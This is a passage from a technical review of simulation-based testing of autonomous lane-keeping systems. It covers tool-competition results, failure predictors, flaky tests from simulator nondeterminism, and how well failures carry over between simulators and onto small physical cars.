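One doubt about ITS4SDC is that its training data may have included some of the contest's roads. SensoDat was already public, and the tool was probably submitted with a trained model, since it took only 0.30 seconds to initialise, about the same as the random baseline.

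The contest's diversity measure is only the average curvature of the selected roads, so it can't show whether they are near-copies of one another. A second contest that year, described in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), had only one entrant to compare with random choice.

### The 2026 contests

In 2026 the task changed to prioritization. *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, by Prakash, Birchler and colleagues, reports that the tools received each road's points and, for training, whether the car had failed on it. Under the rules in *Competition Overview*, entrants chose between ICST and SBFT, and the organisers ranked the two groups separately.

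EagleSemble was an entrant in the ICST contest, which Aryan, Starace and colleagues cover in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*. *EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition*, by Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio, describes the tool as a transformer that uses the geometry of road segments to rank roads by their predicted likelihood of failure.

ITEP4SDC was the only entrant in the SBFT contest. It ranks roads by a failure probability predicted from curvature, angles and lengths (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*). *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the tool on suites of 10 to 200 roads drawn at random from SensoDat.

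| | ITEP4SDC | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean APFD | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Simulation time to the first failure | 55 s | 146 s |
| Time to compute the order | 0.78 s | 0.46 s |

ITEP4SDC ordered only 5,941 suites and failed on the other 35,659, and the organisers had not found out why. Its averages cover only those 14% of suites, while the random baseline ordered all of them. If the tester fell back on a random order whenever ITEP4SDC failed, the mean APFD would be about 0.54.

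ITEP4SDC's score of 0.79 is hard to interpret, even for the suites it ordered. At SensoDat's overall failure rate of 39%, a perfect ordering would score only 0.81, so either ITEP4SDC ordered these suites almost perfectly or they contained fewer failures than average. To settle this, the organisers would need to publish the best possible score for those 5,941 suites. The random baseline's score on them would not help, because it averages 0.50 at any failure rate.

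The cost-aware formula in the 2026 report also differs from the standard one. It subtracts from 1 the average cumulative cost at which failures appear, as a share of the total cost, and then adds 1/(2m), where m is the number of failures. For the six-road suite with the 30-second failure first, this gives 0.95 instead of 0.81. If only the first of six equally long tests fails, the result is 1.33, although the score should never exceed 1. The error shrinks as the number of failures grows. A random order should average exactly 0.50 under the standard formula, and the reported average of 0.52 fits the altered one. ITEP4SDC's cost-aware score of 0.83 is therefore probably slightly too high as well.

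### Learning the road or the generator's habits

A predictor could learn which roads are physically hard to drive, but it could also learn how a particular generator builds its failing roads. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for features associated with failure in 6,122 SensoDat drives, half of them failures. They used instance-space analysis, which selects the features most closely related to the outcome and projects the tests onto a plane. The projection is designed to make each feature rise steadily in one direction and to separate failures from passes.

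The team started with 19 features of the road and 181 of the drive, such as steering and stability control activity, and kept five of each. Failures clustered on roads with a long straight followed by a sharp bend, which makes physical sense. The team then trained five kinds of classifier on the selected features. Random forest, which combines many decision trees, did best overall.

| Features | Share of predicted failures that failed | Share of failures predicted |
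|---|---|---|
| Road only | 91% | 87% |
| Drive only | 76% | 81% |
| Both | 96% | 92% |

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the combined model for predicting outcomes without simulation. But steering and stability-control data exist only after the car has driven the road, so only the first row is relevant to choosing roads.

That row also comes from an artificial mix of half failing and half passing roads. In a suite where 5% of roads fail, only about 35% of the model's predicted failures would be correct if it caught the same share of failing roads and wrongly flagged the same share of passing ones.

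Some of the strongest features suggest that the model learned more than the physics of driving. Road length had the strongest correlation with failure (−0.71), with the car failing more often on shorter roads. A longer road normally gives a car more chances to fail, so shortness itself is unlikely to cause the failures. On the random roads in the SDC-Scissor study, length ranked eighth and the radius of the tightest bend ranked first.

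The link with length may come from how the generators search. Frenetic, for example, mirrors or reverses a failing road, which preserves its length and the sharpness of its bends. If many failing roads are variants of a few short ones, a classifier can do well by recognising features the variants share. Random splits make this easier because they can put one variant in the training data and another in the test data. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues used a random split, and the 2025 contest also took its training and test roads from the same collections.

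Altitude is another suspicious feature. The team suggests that the car rolls in sharp turns and its sensor registers the change in height. A brief roll should affect the maximum altitude much more than the average altitude, yet both have a correlation of 0.47 with failure. The altitude difference between failed and passed tests may have lasted for the whole drive, for instance because some campaigns used a different part of the map.

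The team reports including every failing test and an equal number of passing ones. That gives about 3,061 failures, but SensoDat contains 12,654, so they must have used a different failure criterion or only part of the dataset.

A fairer test would use different generators for training and testing. For example, a tester could train a model on roads from Frenetic and its extension FreneticV, then test it on roads from AmbieGen. If the accuracy dropped sharply, much of the original result would have come from patterns specific to the generators.

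### Changing the agent

Khatiri and colleagues tested whether a predictor still works when a different agent drives the same roads. They trained their four models on drives by one agent and tested them on drives by the other.

| Training data | Test data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | BeamNG.AI, moderate | 68% |
| Driver.AI | BeamNG.AI, moderate | 42% |
| Driver.AI | Driver.AI | 49% |
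| BeamNG.AI, moderate | Driver.AI | 48% |

Models trained on Driver.AI's outcomes did worse than chance at predicting BeamNG.AI's, and one was right only 35% of the time. Features that go with failure for one agent can evidently go with success for the other. Accuracy hardly fell when models trained on BeamNG.AI's outcomes predicted Driver.AI's, but predictions for Driver.AI had been poor to begin with.

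This is a harder case than most regression testing, where the new software is usually a modified version of the old. Two versions of one agent probably fail on more of the same roads than BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI do. The contests didn't test prediction across software versions, because their tools predicted outcomes recorded under the same conditions as the training data. Testing it directly would require driving the same roads before and after a software change.

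There is also little evidence for steering networks. SDC-Scissor, SDC-Prioritizer and the contests used agents that know the road in advance. A road's shape is a poor predictor of whether DAVE-2 will misread a camera image. Ali and colleagues tested their road-selection method, presented at the SANER conference in 2026, with several driving systems in the Udacity simulator. The method ranks roads partly by driving difficulty and past failures, so it needs data from earlier drives as well as the road's geometry.

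Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a predictor will need retraining whenever the agent or simulator changes. SDC-Scissor's results with 60 initial drives suggest that about 45 minutes of simulation can be enough. The tester can check the new model by driving a random sample of the roads it would skip. If the lane-keeping system fails on 5 of 50 such roads, it would probably fail on about 10% of all the roads the model skips, and the tester can lower the model's threshold for selecting a road.

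## Tests that pass and fail on the same road

Tools that predict which roads will cause failures learn from recorded outcomes, most of which come from driving each road only once. If the same agent drives the same road again, the outcome may change. Testers call such a test flaky. Flakiness is a particular problem when the car barely passes or barely fails, because a difference of a few centimetres can change the result.

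### Why two drives differ

Many driving simulators use game engines. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) describes a game engine's main loop, which reads the inputs, advances the physics by one time step and draws the scene. Games often set each time step to the duration of the previous frame to keep pace with real time on any computer. The steps then vary with the computer's load, so the same steering commands can produce slightly different paths.

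Steering commands can also lag behind the camera images. In asynchronous mode, the simulator doesn't wait for the driving agent, so the car keeps moving while the network processes an image, and processor load can lengthen this delay. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for each command. In either mode, processor load can change the order in which parallel calculations finish. Rounding errors are repeatable if the order stays the same, but a different order can give a slightly different result.

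The agent can also vary between runs. Li and colleagues found that all eight of their autopilots varied in basic acceleration, and seven in basic braking. A car that reaches a bend 5% faster needs about 10% more grip. By contrast, Amini, Naseri and Nejati detected no randomness in the neural networks they ran alone in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). But CARLA and BeamNG added random noise to every camera image, so a network could receive different inputs on each drive.

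### One late command at a bend

Suppose the command to turn into a bend arrives one control step late. The car first travels straight on for a distance of v · Δt, where v is its speed and Δt the length of the step. If it then turns as planned, its whole arc lies that much too far forward. Once the car has turned through an angle φ, it is too far towards the outside of the bend by about:

sideways shift = v · Δt · sin φ

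The table uses a control step of 0.05 seconds.

| Speed | Shift after turning 30° | Shift after turning 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 0.17 m | 0.35 m |
| 43 km/h | 0.30 m | 0.60 m |
| 70 km/h | 0.49 m | 0.97 m |

If the car normally takes a right-angle bend at 25 km/h with a lane margin of 0.2 metres on the outside, one late command reduces the margin to −0.15 metres and the test fails. A sharp bend also leaves less time to correct the shift, although the formula doesn't include the radius. The margin would shrink less than the table shows if the network recovers well, but could shrink more if several commands in a row are late.

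### How far the path varies

Chance and colleagues measured how much the simulator itself contributes to variation between runs, without using a steering network. They had cars and pedestrians follow fixed waypoints at a junction in CARLA, running in synchronous mode with a fixed time step. They repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times and report the standard deviation of position at the moment in the scenario when it was largest.

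Without a collision, the cars' positions varied by up to 3 centimetres in one scenario and 7 in another. After a car hit a pedestrian, they varied by up to 59 centimetres. All deviations stayed below 1 centimetre when the team kept processor and graphics load to 75% or less and ignored everything after a collision. A fixed time step and synchronous mode were therefore not enough to keep deviations that small on a busy computer.

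Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical, while three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a set of ten repeats would include no such deviation about 97% of the time.

### Flaky lane-keeping tests

Amini and colleagues generated 1,000 random roads for the tool competition's set-up and had BeamNG.AI drive each one ten times. The verdict changed on only nine roads, about 1%. On 128 roads, the fitness value varied by more than 5% of the largest variation seen on any road. The developers of SDC-Scissor found 1 to 5% flaky tests, depending on how they defined failure, and removed them from their dataset. Removing them probably made prediction look easier, because flaky roads tend to lie near the edge of failure.

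A search for roads near the pass/fail limit will produce a higher proportion of flaky roads than random generation does. Suppose the margins on random roads are spread evenly over a two-metre range, and the verdict can change only when the margin is within 1 centimetre of the limit. Then 1% of random roads are flaky, compared with 10% of roads whose margin is within 10 centimetres of the limit.

Both studies used agents that know the road in advance, so their rates may not apply to DAVE-2, a camera-based network that can also react to image noise and to small changes in its view.

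### Flaky traffic scenarios

Tests with other traffic are often much flakier. Amini and colleagues checked four requirements in a small town: keeping to the lane, keeping clear of other vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects, and reaching the destination. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied whole scenarios and found that more than 31% could be flaky. Their larger follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used CARLA and MetaDrive and ran every test ten times. The table covers Amini and colleagues' four town set-ups and the follow-up. A range shows the lowest and highest rates among the four requirements.

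| Study | Simulator and agent | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, BeamNG.AI | 1,000 | 23–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a classical controller) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser (one network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ (one network) | 220 | 44% |
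| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in network | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Osikowicz and colleagues define flakiness more broadly. They count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any kind changes, even if the car fails every time.

BeamNG.AI's lane-keeping result changed between pass and fail in 67% of the town tests, compared with 1% of the tests on empty roads. The two set-ups compute the lane measure differently, but the gap is so large that the traffic and the more complex scene probably cause most of the flakiness. The figures for traffic are therefore a poor guide to flakiness on the competition roads.

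TransFuser's 40% was also for lane keeping. Amini and colleagues suggest that a single network lets small differences between images directly affect its driving, while Pylot's separate controller can correct for some of them. DAVE-2 is also a single network, so it may have the same weakness. In the CARLA follow-up, however, the number of lane departures hardly varied between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.32 for collisions with vehicles. This is only weak evidence that lane-keeping results are consistent, since the count of a rare violation can't vary much.

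Osikowicz and colleagues also checked when two runs first differ. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three observations, so the researchers mainly blame how the simulator sets up a scenario. Their similarity score for two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but small differences can produce a score that low. The score multiplies 480 separate similarities, so it falls below 10% even if they average 99.5%.

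### False frontier pairs

Flakiness can produce a frontier pair, with one pass and one failure, even when both roads are equally difficult. If a road fails with probability p and the agent drives two identical copies once each, the chance of one pass and one failure is:

2 · p · (1 − p)

If each copy is driven n times and the pair is accepted only when one copy passes every run and the other fails every run, this probability falls to 2 · (p · (1 − p))ⁿ.

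| Failure probability of both copies | False pair, one drive each | False pair, three drives each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |

DeepJanus rejects identical roads, but moving one control point by a metre may hardly change the difficulty, so one road can pass and the other fail by chance. Such a false pair gets the best possible score on DeepJanus's second fitness function. When two pairs are close together, the archive keeps the one with the more similar roads, so a false pair can replace a real one. The risk grows as the search continues. If the search tries ten pairs of nearly identical roads and every road fails 10% of the time, the chance of at least one false pair is 86%.

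The failure probability p determines how misleading a false pair is. If both roads fail half the time, they are at the edge of failure, and the only mistake is to attribute their different results to the small difference between them. If both fail 5% of the time, the pair wrongly places the edge of failure at roads where the car nearly always passes.

Repeating the drives for the final archive takes little time compared with the search. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, the better DAVE-2 model had about 14 frontier pairs per run. Two more drives on each of those 28 roads would take about 32 minutes at 34 seconds per drive, while the search took more than 11 hours. But requiring all drives to agree also removes useful pairs. If one road fails 10% of the time and the other 90%, three drives on each road will all give the expected result only 53% of the time. It is better to keep such a pair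 and report how often each road failed.

### How many drives are needed

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a test on a given road fails 10% or 50% of the time. The tester runs it n times and concludes 50% if the number of failures reaches a threshold, and 10% otherwise. The binomial distribution gives the smallest n that keeps the chance of a wrong conclusion within a chosen limit, whichever rate is true.

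| Highest chance of error | Drives | Failures needed to decide on 50% | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 5% | 13 | 4 | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 25 | 7 | 14 minutes |

Comparing two roads takes more drives when both failure rates are unknown. If the true rates are 10% and 50%, about 20 drives on each road give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

Driving each road thirteen times is practical for a few important roads but not for every candidate in a search, because 1,200 candidates would take about 147 hours.

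### Fitness values and tool comparisons

Random variation also biases a search that keeps the hardest road found so far. Suppose ten roads are equally hard and their measured margins vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. On average, the lowest of the ten measurements will be about 15 centimetres below the true margin. MAP-Elites would keep that road in its cell, and a harder road with a more typical drive might not replace it. Driving a road again before it replaces another would reduce this bias.

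Amini and colleagues tested the effect on random search by comparing a version that drove each test once with one that drove it ten times and kept the worst result. For lane keeping with CARLA's autopilot, the first version found 203 failing tests out of 1,000 and the second found 611, but the second used ten times as much simulation. At the first version's failure rate, 10,000 single drives on different tests would have found about 2,030 failures. Repeated drives make a verdict more reliable, but they find fewer failures than the same number of drives on different tests.

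Repeated driving alone can't explain another of the results. For distance from other vehicles, the reported counts were 0 failures when each test was driven once and 645 tests that failed at least once in ten drives. If so, at least 6.5% of all drives failed, and 1,000 single drives should have produced about 65 failures. The number 645 may be in the wrong table, since it is also the count of tests in that set-up whose fitness varied by more than 5%.

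Amini and colleagues conclude that flakiness affects absolute failure counts more than comparisons between tools. This seems right for the 2023 competition. CRAG completed about 266 valid drives per run with BeamNG.AI. If 5% of those roads were flaky and each failed half the time, flakiness would give CRAG's failure count a standard deviation of about 1.8, much smaller than its lead of 13 failures over RIGAA. The results for DAVE-2 are less certain, because several tools found only a few failures and the rate of flaky tests could be higher.

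When developers run tests automatically after each software change, a flaky test can also make a build fail without revealing a fault in the driving software, as Birchler and colleagues point out.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to use synchronous mode, fixed time steps and fixed random seeds, and to keep the computer's load moderate, which may mean running fewer simulations in parallel. However, synchronous mode hides the effect of slow responses, because the simulator waits while the network computes and a real car keeps moving. Testers can include this effect and keep the test repeatable by adding a fixed delay to every command.

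Repeated drives take more simulation time, so they are best reserved for roads near the boundary between passing and failing and for failures that someone will investigate. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, driven ten times each. For lane keeping, that would take less than three hours. But if only 1% of roads are flaky, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including no flaky roads. Choosing roads with small lane margins would make the check more useful.

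Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests after one drive. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that were flagged.

| Set-up | Classifier's F1 score | Score from calling every test flaky |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 85% | at least 78% |
| Pylot | 82% | at least 37% |
| BeamNG.AI in the town | 96% | at least 81% |

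The last column is calculated from the share of tests whose fitness varied by more than 5%. Only the Pylot result is far better than this simple guess. Each classifier also had to be trained on 1,000 tests driven ten times each, and the team expects a new simulator or agent to need a new classifier. They didn't train one for the competition roads, where so few verdicts changed. A small lane margin is a simpler warning sign there.

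Shortening a failing test can also make the failure easier to reproduce, because a shorter drive leaves less time for small differences between runs to grow. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tried this in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, using a simulated rover that steers from camera images and must stay within track lines. Their method moves the starting point closer to the failure and uses 30 drives to check that the same failure still occurs. A faster version first checks many candidates with a single drive. Its shortened tests typically reproduced the failure every time on two circuits and more than 80% of the time on the third. The rover's listed starting state includes its position and direction but not its speed, which a tester would have to add for a car entering a bend.

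Another proposal, from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, is to trust a result more when two simulators agree.

Testers can use existing tools to report a failure probability instead of a single verdict, by repeating the drive and calculating a confidence interval. Five failures in ten drives give a 95% Wilson interval of 24 to 76%. Ten passes in a row still leave an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 73 passes in a row, or about 41 minutes of simulated driving for one road.

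## Whether failures recur in other simulators and on small physical cars

A failure that recurs across repeated drives in one simulator may not occur in another simulator or on a physical car. The scene may look different in the new setting, so the steering network receives unfamiliar images. The car may move differently because its steering, tyres and delays differ. The network itself may also differ, because developers often retrain it for the new setting. If all three change at once and the failure disappears, the tester can't tell which change removed it.

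*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* uses "false confidence" for a system that passes in simulation but fails in reality, and "false alarms" for failures that occur only in simulation. False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms waste engineers' time.

### Carrying a road to another simulator

Most tools store a road as control points, so another simulator can build the same road from those points. *Two is Better Than One* did this with BeamNG, Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator, which models a small physical car. It gave all three the same asphalt, line colours and grass, took 20 images a second and limited the speed to 30 km/h. It also trained each network on equal numbers of images from the three simulators, so retraining can't explain a difference in outcome.

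Differences remain after this work. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a 70-metre road with three bends on which one network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey Car. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a segment shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn. The car in Udacity also couldn't steer as sharply as the other two.

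Testers can compare the pass/fail result for each road, or the share of failures in each cell of a feature map. Comparing cells is less sensitive to chance differences between single drives, but it can hide differences on individual roads.

### Merging two feature maps

The team calls two general-purpose simulators used together "digital siblings". They used BeamNG and Udacity to predict failures in the Donkey Car simulator. Their target was therefore a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular car, and not the physical car itself. The method has three steps:

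1. Run DeepHyperion's search separately in each sibling.
2. Drive each sibling's roads in the other one, so that both maps contain the same roads.
3. Calculate the share of failures in each cell for each simulator, and multiply the two shares.

The grid below uses invented values.

| Cell | Failures in BeamNG | Failures in Udacity | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn, gentle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
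| 1 turn, sharp | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 turns, gentle | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 3 turns, sharp | 50% | 40% | 20% |

A cell where DAVE-2 fails only in Udacity drops to zero. This worked well for one cell, with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, where DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG and drove all the roads correctly in the Donkey Car simulator. In a cell with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, it failed every test in Udacity and BeamNG and half the tests in the Donkey Car simulator. If the curvature is per metre, that bend has a radius of about 4.3 metres, far below Frenilla's 10-metre limit.

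The merged value is the product of the two simulators' failure rates, so it can differ from the share of roads that fail in both. If two of a cell's four roads fail in each simulator, the product is 25%, whether the same two roads fail in both (a true share of 50%) or no road does (0%). The team drove every road in both simulators, so they could have counted the shared failures directly.

They measured how well failures were predicted by the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve plots precision, the share of predicted failures that are real, against recall, the share of real failures that are predicted, as the threshold for predicting a failure changes. An area of 1 means perfect prediction. A target cell counted as failing if at least one of its tests failed.

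| Network | Camera images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DAVE-2 | Translated | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The merged map did best in four of the six rows. Its average is 0.60, compared with 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity. Merging therefore mainly helps testers who would otherwise have used Udacity. Those who would have used BeamNG gain little from running every road a second time. The team didn't test whether the small difference from BeamNG could be due to chance.

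For the rows marked "translated", the team used CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one style to another without matched pairs. It made the simulated images look like real camera images during both training and driving. On random roads in the Donkey Car simulator, networks trained this way finished 95% of drives, compared with 69% for those trained on plain simulated images. But the siblings predicted these networks' failures less well, with an average area of 0.51 for the merged maps instead of 0.68. Part of that drop may come from a different failure rate, which affects this measure. The target also used translated images, so the experiment can't show whether translation brings simulated results closer to those of a physical car.

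### Fewer false alarms, more missed failures

Requiring simulators to agree removes false alarms but also loses real failures. Suppose 20 of 100 cells fail on the target, and each simulator detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the other 80. Each simulator then flags 16 real failures and 16 false alarms.

| Rule | Real failures found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
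| One simulator | 16 | 16 | 50% | 80% |
| Both agree, independent errors | 12.8 | 3.2 | 80% | 64% |
| Both agree, identical errors | 16 | 16 | 50% | 80% |

If the errors are independent, the tester avoids about 13 false alarms but misses about three more failures. This is a good trade when each alarm leads to an expensive physical test, but not when the aim is to show that the car is safe, because every missed failure adds to false confidence. A tester can instead first investigate cells where both simulators fail, and keep cells where only one fails on a second list.

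Agreement between simulators doesn't show that their results are correct if they all make the same errors. The three simulators all show a clean, sunny scene on flat ground, so they could all miss a failure caused by glare or a noisy camera. Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator also share a game engine, Unity, and a physics engine, PhysX. However, BeamNG's results predicted the Donkey Car results better than Udacity's did in five of the six rows above, so shared software alone doesn't make two simulators agree.

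### Searching in two simulators at once

The digital-siblings method runs a separate search in each simulator and may spend much of its time on failures that occur in only one. MultiSim, presented in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tests every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It looks for roads that differ from earlier ones and on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators, by similar distances.

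The team then took up to three failing roads from each failing cell and tested each one five times in a third simulator. A failure counted as confirmed only if the car failed all five times. Across all pairs of simulators and three driving models, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 65% of those from digital siblings and 47% of those from single-simulator searches.

The comparison favours MultiSim because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators, or ten drives in all, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in one of those two during the search. Even so, for DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many confirmed failures per run as the best pair of simulators. A tester could therefore search in one simulator and check the results in others afterwards. The checks took a little over 25 hours in the whole study, compared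 with about 1,395 hours for the searches.

Only 55% of the roads on which DAVE-2 failed in both BeamNG and Udacity were confirmed as failures in the Donkey Car simulator. A failure that occurs in two simulators may therefore not recur consistently in a third. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey Car instead, 99% of the failures were confirmed in Udacity. That figure may overstate how well failures carry over between simulators, because the Udacity car steers less sharply and probably fails more easily on tight bends. None of these roads was tested on a physical car.

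The team also trained a classifier to predict which roads the two simulators would disagree on, so that MultiSim could skip them. On the feature map for DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the passing and the failing cells. Skipping these roads saves time, but they are also where failures begin, so a search that keeps only roads on which the simulators agree tends to discard the ones DeepJanus is designed to find.

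### The Donkey Car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical Donkey Car with its simulator. The car, a 1:16 scale model, drove at up to 5 km/h on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the cameras. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each setting on 30 laps of manual driving.

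The physical car had no sensor for its position in the lane, so the team estimated it from the camera images. They used CycleGAN to make simulated images with known positions look real, then trained a network to read the position from them. Its average error on real images was 2.3 centimetres. In normal driving, the car's position differed significantly between simulation and reality, but its steering angles did not. The physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often.

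To cause failures, Stocco and colleagues added 19 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, noise and fog, to the camera images at five strengths. They drove each of the resulting 285 combinations of network and disturbance for one lap in each setting.

| Outcome | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

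The total number of failures rose only from 197 in simulation to 206 on the physical car, but the physical car recovered much less often. In the team's analysis, 25 of the 86 drives that passed in simulation (29%) failed on the physical car, so a simulated pass was weak evidence of safety. The team's totals imply that about nine in ten of the drives that failed in simulation also failed physically, which made a simulated failure a fairly good warning here.

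Adversarial images, which contain a pattern computed to mislead the network, had the opposite effect. The failure was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and was never worse on the physical car. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated drives and in none of the physical ones.

The team also looked for a way to choose which tests that passed in simulation to repeat on the physical car. They ran each image through the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off, and used the spread of the steering angles as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the 42 drives with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures that the simulation had missed. The paper reports that this would save about 13 hours, but skipping 44 tests at its stated five minutes each saves less than four hours.

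These results are only indirect evidence about generated roads, because the track never changed and the failures came from altered images. The separate training also makes it hard to tell which of the three possible causes produced a difference. With one lap per condition, some mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Separating appearance from movement

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested the same two agents in every setting, so retraining cannot explain differences in results between settings. One agent was a DAVE-2 network trained on real images. The other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Both had to stay on an indoor track and avoid obstacles.

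The experiments used full simulation, ordinary physical driving and two mixed set-ups. In one mixed set-up, the physical car moved around the room while the agent received simulated images from the matching position. In the other, the agent received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows failed runs.

| Agent and test | Physical | Simulation | Physical car, simulated images | Physical car, virtual obstacles |
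|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The second row is a false alarm with a fairly clear cause. DAVE-2 kept failing when a physical car replaced the simulated one but stopped failing when it received real images, so the problem was the appearance of the scene, made worse by training only on real images. The third row shows false confidence, since the simulation did not reveal the network's trouble with the unfamiliar room.

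When the team gave the modular system the true obstacle positions instead of the detected ones, it passed all eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs, so the physical failures came from detecting obstacles and not from steering. However, the original difference between four failures in eight physical runs and none in eight simulated runs has a p-value of about 0.08. Only the result for DAVE-2 at the bend is statistically strong by itself.

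The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the physical one with the same throttle. In left turns, its average radius was 0.98 metres, compared with 1.79 metres for the physical car. The simulated car could therefore pass a sharp left bend on which the physical car would run wide. The obstacle tests may not have needed such tight turns.

Virtual obstacles in real images gave the closest match to physical driving, which is unsurprising because everything except the obstacles was real. For road generation, the equivalent would be to draw new lane markings into the camera image while the car drives across an open floor. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how closely drawn markings lined up with real ones and found average errors of 1 to 17 pixels, but they didn't test whether a network could use the drawn markings to drive.

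Image translation is cheaper because it needs no physical car. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that it can introduce false details, takes extra computing time and does not correct errors in the simulated car's movement. A translator that slightly shifts a lane marking could create a failure or hide one. A tester therefore has to compare the resulting drives with physical ones, even if the images look realistic.

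### From an indoor track to a road

A small car has a real camera, motor and delays, so testing on one can reveal problems that don't appear in a clean simulation. At 5 km/h, the Donkey Car in *Mind the Gap!* moves about 7 centimetres between images, or 13% of the track's width. A road car at 25 km/h moves about 9% of the width of a four-metre lane between images at 20 images a second. A late steering command therefore matters about as much on the small track as on a full-size road.

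The small cars in the 2025 experiment moved too slowly to reproduce the slides that happen when BeamNG.AI enters a bend too fast. At 0.6 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 1.1 metres, which was typical of the experiment, a car needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.03 to avoid sliding. Small cars also lack the weight and suspension that affect how a road car turns.

The track in *Mind the Gap!* also gave the car a lot of room. Scaled up 16 times, it would be 8.3 metres wide, about twice the width of a normal lane, and the car could use all of it. A network that stays on this track might still cross the line of an ordinary lane.

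There is little direct evidence about whether results from small cars carry over to full-size ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 235 studies, only one of which examines whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. A useful experiment would test the same generated roads in simulation and with a full-size car on a test track, and report the results for all four combinations of pass and fail. It should include roads that the car barely passes or barely fails, since simulation and track are most likely to disagree on those.

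### Newer driving models

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* also applies road-shape search to two models with more recent designs than DAVE-2. One is a vision transformer (ViT), which compares all parts of an image before it predicts a steering angle. The other, TCP, combines the camera image with planned waypoints, which give it some information about the road ahead that DAVE-2 doesn't receive. All three models learned from a program that steered along the lane centre.

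The next table shows results for the search with BeamNG and Donkey Car, with failures checked in Udacity. Its last two columns give the share of the time budget used before the first confirmed failure, as a range across simulators or simulator pairs.

| Model | Failures confirmed | Confirmed failures per run | First one, single simulator | First one, two simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 99% | 23.0 | 22–26% | 35–56% |
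| ViT | 98% | 15.5 | 37–51% | 34–60% |
| TCP | 26% | 4.1 | 59–80% | 31–41% |

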